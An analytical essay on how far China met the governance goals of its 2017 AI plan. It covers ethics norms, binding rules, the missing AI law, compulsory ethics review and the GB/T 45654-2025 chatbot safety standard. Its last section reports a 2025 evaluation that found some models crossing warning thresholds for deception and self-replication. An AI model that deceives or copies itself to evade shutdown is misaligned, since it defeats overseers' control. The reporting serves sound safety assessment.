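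Later documents reused the committee's wording. The 2023 initiative lists the four qualities "auditable, supervisable, traceable, trustworthy" in the same order as the 2019 principles. It also repeats their requirement that AI safeguard social security and respect human rights and interests, and it takes the clause on human control word for word from the 2021 norms. The initiative mentions neither the plan nor the committee, but its drafters almost certainly worked from the committee's texts. The plan therefore influenced the initiative, and through it TC260's framework, only at second or third hand. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* starts its account of official Chinese AI ethics with the 2017 plan. That is the right place to start, but it doesn't follow that everything later came from the plan.

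Much of what the committee added probably came from the international debate. The plan had already mentioned interpretability and tracing responsibility, but it did not include a right to stop a system or make trustworthiness a goal. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", with a checklist for developers that includes a question about a stop button. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May, and the G20, which includes China, endorsed a version of them in June, about a week before the Chinese principles came out. Nobody has shown that the committee copied any of these, but the ministry had asked it to look for areas of international cooperation, so its members had reason to follow the debate. By July 2021 the vocabulary was well established in China. That month CAICT, a state research institute,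 and JD Explore Academy, a branch of JD.com, published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, two months before the committee put "trustworthy" beside "controllable".

The boom in large language models came too late to explain the clause on human control. Such models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, already existed when the committee wrote it, but most of the public first met them through ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after the norms. The boom does help explain why the clause rose from an expert committee's norms to a speech by China's president. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found safety concerns moving up Beijing's list of priorities. Geopolitechs attributes version 2.0 of the framework to models that had become agents and to small open-source models that made AI easier to obtain. The boom explains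 the Politburo's wording less well. The 2025 account doesn't mention generative AI, language models or agents, and Helen Toner of CSET, in the DigiChina forum, was struck by how consistent it was with earlier Party messaging.

None of these explanations accounts well for fairness between countries. The dispute with the United States over chips explains it better. That dispute also explains Xi's complaint in 2026 that some governments stretch "national security" too far in AI, though Chinese law itself defines the term broadly. Xi left fairness out of the phrase when he addressed the Politburo, which would make sense if it were mainly a message to foreign governments. But he also left it out in Shanghai, in front of foreign leaders, and made the point separately by warning against a "new historical injustice" in AI.

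## The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and what was achieved

Part II(3) of the plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. For each year, China's State Council set numerical targets for the AI industry and a goal for the government on laws, norms or assessment.

| Date | Governance goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Initial ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
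| 2025 | Initial laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems; capabilities for safety assessment and *guankong* | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | More complete laws and regulations, ethical norms and policy systems | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Readers can check the figures against industry statistics, although ministries may disagree about which companies belong in the "core". It is much harder to show that the governance goals were missed, because "initial" could describe one regulation or twenty, and the State Council did not say which dangers an assessment should be able to detect.

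The goals for 2025 are more demanding than those for 2020 and include, for the first time, laws, assessment and *guankong* (management and control by the authorities). For 2030, the State Council asked for more complete laws, norms and policies but set no further goal for assessment.

China easily met the 2020 goal, which called for ethical norms and regulations in only "some areas". The expert committee's 2019 principles set out ethical norms, and rules in force from January 2020 required labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning.

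### What the State Council wanted built

Parts V(1) and V(4) clarify the purpose of the 2025 goal. Part V(4) describes two tiers of supervision, one to hold designers accountable and one to monitor how people use the product. Together they should cover the whole process, from the design of an algorithm to its application. For a program that diagnoses illness, for instance, supervisors would check at the design tier whether the developer had tested it on suitable patients, and at the application tier whether a hospital was using it for the diseases it was built for.

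The traceability and accountability system in Part V(1) would connect technical records with legal liability. After a wrong diagnosis involving AI, for example, investigators would need records of the data, the software version and the people involved, and a court would need rules on who is liable. The State Council therefore asked for research on civil and criminal responsibility.

The test methods and safety certification in Part V(4), and a test platform that works across fields, are meant to find problems before anyone gets hurt. The State Council set no dates for them, so their only deadline is the general goal for 2025.

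### Binding rules, but no AI law

On law, China had a good deal to show by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had issued binding rules on four subjects:

- **Recommendation algorithms**, from March 2022. Services must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those able to influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the government.
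- **Synthetic media**, from January 2023. Providers must label realistic generated content that could mislead the public.
- **Generative AI**, from August 2023. Public services able to influence opinion must undergo a safety assessment and file their algorithms.
- **Labelling**, from September 2025. Generated content needs labels that people can see and others embedded in the file's data.

More Chinese AI rules have followed, including measures from five agencies on services that simulate human personalities and emotions, according to a list kept by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

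These rules carry out parts of the 2017 programme. Filing gives regulators a record of an algorithm, and labels help people trace a picture or recording back to a machine. But the rules rank below laws passed by the legislature. Where no higher law applies, a departmental rule can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines, so a regulator that wants to do more needs authority from another law.

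The legislature's main contribution was to amend the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, though the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, the day after the target year ended. A new article on AI commits the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told *Legal Daily* in July 2026 that the new provisions give a solid legal basis for "trustworthy, reliable and controllable" AI. That seems generous, because the article sets out tasks for the state and leaves the duties of developers to other rules.

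China still has no dedicated AI law, though officials promised in 2026 to move faster on one. In March, Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, presented its annual *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026). He listed laws that the committee would "formulate", including ones on childcare and Antarctica, but for AI he promised only to "strengthen legislative research".

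The State Council sounded more eager in May, when it said in the preface to its annual legislative plan that it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. But the plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, lists no AI law among the 14 drafts due to go to the legislature that year or among the others in preparation. In July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised faster work on the law, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*.

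The commission repeated the promise on 3 November, when one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said it would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, added that China still had no unified national law on AI.

Three days later the Standing Committee ended a session at which it adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. It also adopted a revised Water Law, which had been one of the State Council's 14 drafts. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. No draft AI law appears to have followed by early December.

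### A shortfall or a sequence

The missing AI law can be seen as a failure to deliver. The State Council wanted initial "laws and regulations" by 2025, and a year later the central law was still being researched and drafted. The council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, so it evidently considered one feasible then.

Zhi defended the delay as a deliberate choice. In his account, China first writes narrow rules for particular problems, then passes a unified law once conditions are ripe. He gave three reasons:

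1. The narrow rules already deal with real problems, such as abuse of face recognition.
2. AI differs so much from one industry to another that a single early law would lapse into empty principles.
3. Court cases, local laws and pilot schemes will show national legislators what works.

Dai Xin of Peking University, whom *Legal Daily* interviewed alongside Zhi, said regulators could reuse tools they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. He thought a national law should set out the values that everyone in the industry must consider and specify which bodies decide what, and by which procedures, without trying to settle every detail.

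The second reason is the most persuasive. A rule for chatbots would be of little use for a surgical robot, and the agencies could write the chatbot rule without waiting for agreement on the robot. The third is weaker in practice, because local laws mostly concern matters other than safety. On 29 July 2026 Jiangsu's provincial legislature reviewed a draft regulation on the AI industry. There was no national law directly above it, so the province borrowed from Shanghai and Shenzhen to define the industry, according to *Xinhua Daily*, the provincial newspaper. The draft includes a safety system that several departments would run together, but most of it concerns cheaper computing power, data and new uses for AI. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local laws as a way of finding the path for national safety rules, but legislators will probably learn more from Jiangsu's draft about promoting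 AI than about restraining it.

Zhi said that legislators must understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how existing regulation works before conditions are ripe. These are sensible requirements, but this test is also hard to fail because a government could always say that it needed to learn more.

In 2017, the State Council had identified some of the gaps he listed. Over the next three to five years, Zhi wanted China to settle the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. He also wanted to move algorithm filing and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher legal rank. English readers could miss that point because China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) translates his word for departmental rules as "administrative regulations", the usual term for the State Council's higher-ranking regulations.

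On the wording alone, China met the legal part of the 2025 goal. The plan does not mention one comprehensive AI law, and binding rules plus an amended statute amount to an "initial" system. The sequence is a reasonable way to regulate a technology that changes this quickly. But the earlier legislative plans suggest that Beijing adopted it only partway through, and the accountability system that Part V(1) called for is still incomplete.

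### Ethics review becomes compulsory

China did better on ethics. The 2021 norms had no means of enforcement, but in September 2023 the government adopted the Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). Global Times reported that these require institutions in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set up a review committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas.

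In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other departments issued separate measures for AI. A draft from August 2025 covered AI work that might endanger health, human dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence A Brave New World* (2025). CSET, which translated the draft, explains that developers had to set up a committee, or use an outside one, to confirm that a system neither endangered lives nor undermined the social order under the Communist Party. Ethics review therefore covers both physical safety and political security, as the word *anquan* does.

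Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists human well-being, fairness and justice, and "controllability and trustworthiness" as the main criteria in the final version. The expert committee had asked developers to meet the last of these as a basic requirement in 2021, and their reviewers now have to examine it. Zhu's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) reports that the measures also single out certain risky work, such as systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect a person's behaviour, mental state or health.

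The obvious weakness is that developers largely review themselves. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces this approach to the 2023 measures and the generative AI rules that came with them. A company's committee knows the product well, but the company's wish to launch it may influence the review. The government is still working out how reviews should be done, and in May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme for ethics review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review*. Even so, the 2023 measures were enough to meet the ethics part of the goal on time.

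### How a chatbot passes

The clearest evidence of a capability for safety assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard for generative AI services that took effect on 1 November 2025. Its full text is in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. It still matters in practice because, according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, set the benchmark for the safety assessment in Article 17 of the generative AI rules, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

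Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the new standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Example | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity or gender | 50 |
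| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy | 20 |
| Failing the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical content | 20 |

A company preparing for assessment needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must update it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can distribute the other 870 of the required 2,000 as it likes. It passes only if at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

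This rate applies to the model's output before any filter removes bad answers, so users of the finished service may see fewer failures. But a model can score well overall despite a serious fault. If a company asked all 2,000 questions, a model that failed all 20 on privacy but passed the rest would score 99 percent.

A model could pass such a test by refusing to answer anything, so the standard also requires companies to test refusals. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a general chatbot cannot avoid politics. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, a model tested on a sample of 300 questions from each set must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those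 it should answer.

A company may not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

The standard mainly measures whether AI is "safe", in the broad sense of *anquan*, rather than "reliable" or "controllable". The group of risks on core values comes first and has the highest minimum number of questions per risk. The two risks for specific services, gross errors and unhelpful answers, partly cover "reliable". A company must also improve accuracy, but accuracy is assessed partly by "mainstream perception", so a correct but unpopular answer could count against a model.

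The standard requires almost nothing about whether the model itself is controllable. The required question banks don't have to include tests of whether an AI agent stops when its operator tells it to, or whether it obeys an instruction to leave a file alone. The standard does require emergency measures and continuous monitoring, and a company must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, but these are controls over the service and its users.

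The authorities' side of the 2025 goal, *guankong*, is stronger. Regulators can see a public service's filing and test results, and the generative AI rules let them order a provider that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service. For chatbots open to the public, it is fair to say that China had both capabilities by the end of 2025.

### Tests for severe risks

More dangerous abilities call for different tests, and Chinese researchers have begun to run them. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an evaluation of leading models in seven areas:

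- cyberattacks,
- biological and chemical risks,
- persuasion and manipulation,
- AI research that runs without human control,
- deception and scheming,
- self-replication, and
- collusion between AI systems.

The laboratory set two thresholds for these risks. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. One that crosses a "red line" poses an intolerable risk, and its developer should suspend development or deployment.

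No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, also crossed it for self-replication or deception. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

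These results describe models from mid-2025. Later models are considerably more capable, so the reassuring results may no longer hold. The design is still useful because it tests something close to operational control. A model that can copy itself to another computer is harder to switch off, however well it answers 2,000 questions. The State Council asked in 2017 for methods to test AI's risk and uncertainty, and this is a serious attempt at one. But it was a research project, and none of the binding rules on algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI or labelling requires a model to pass such an evaluation before release.
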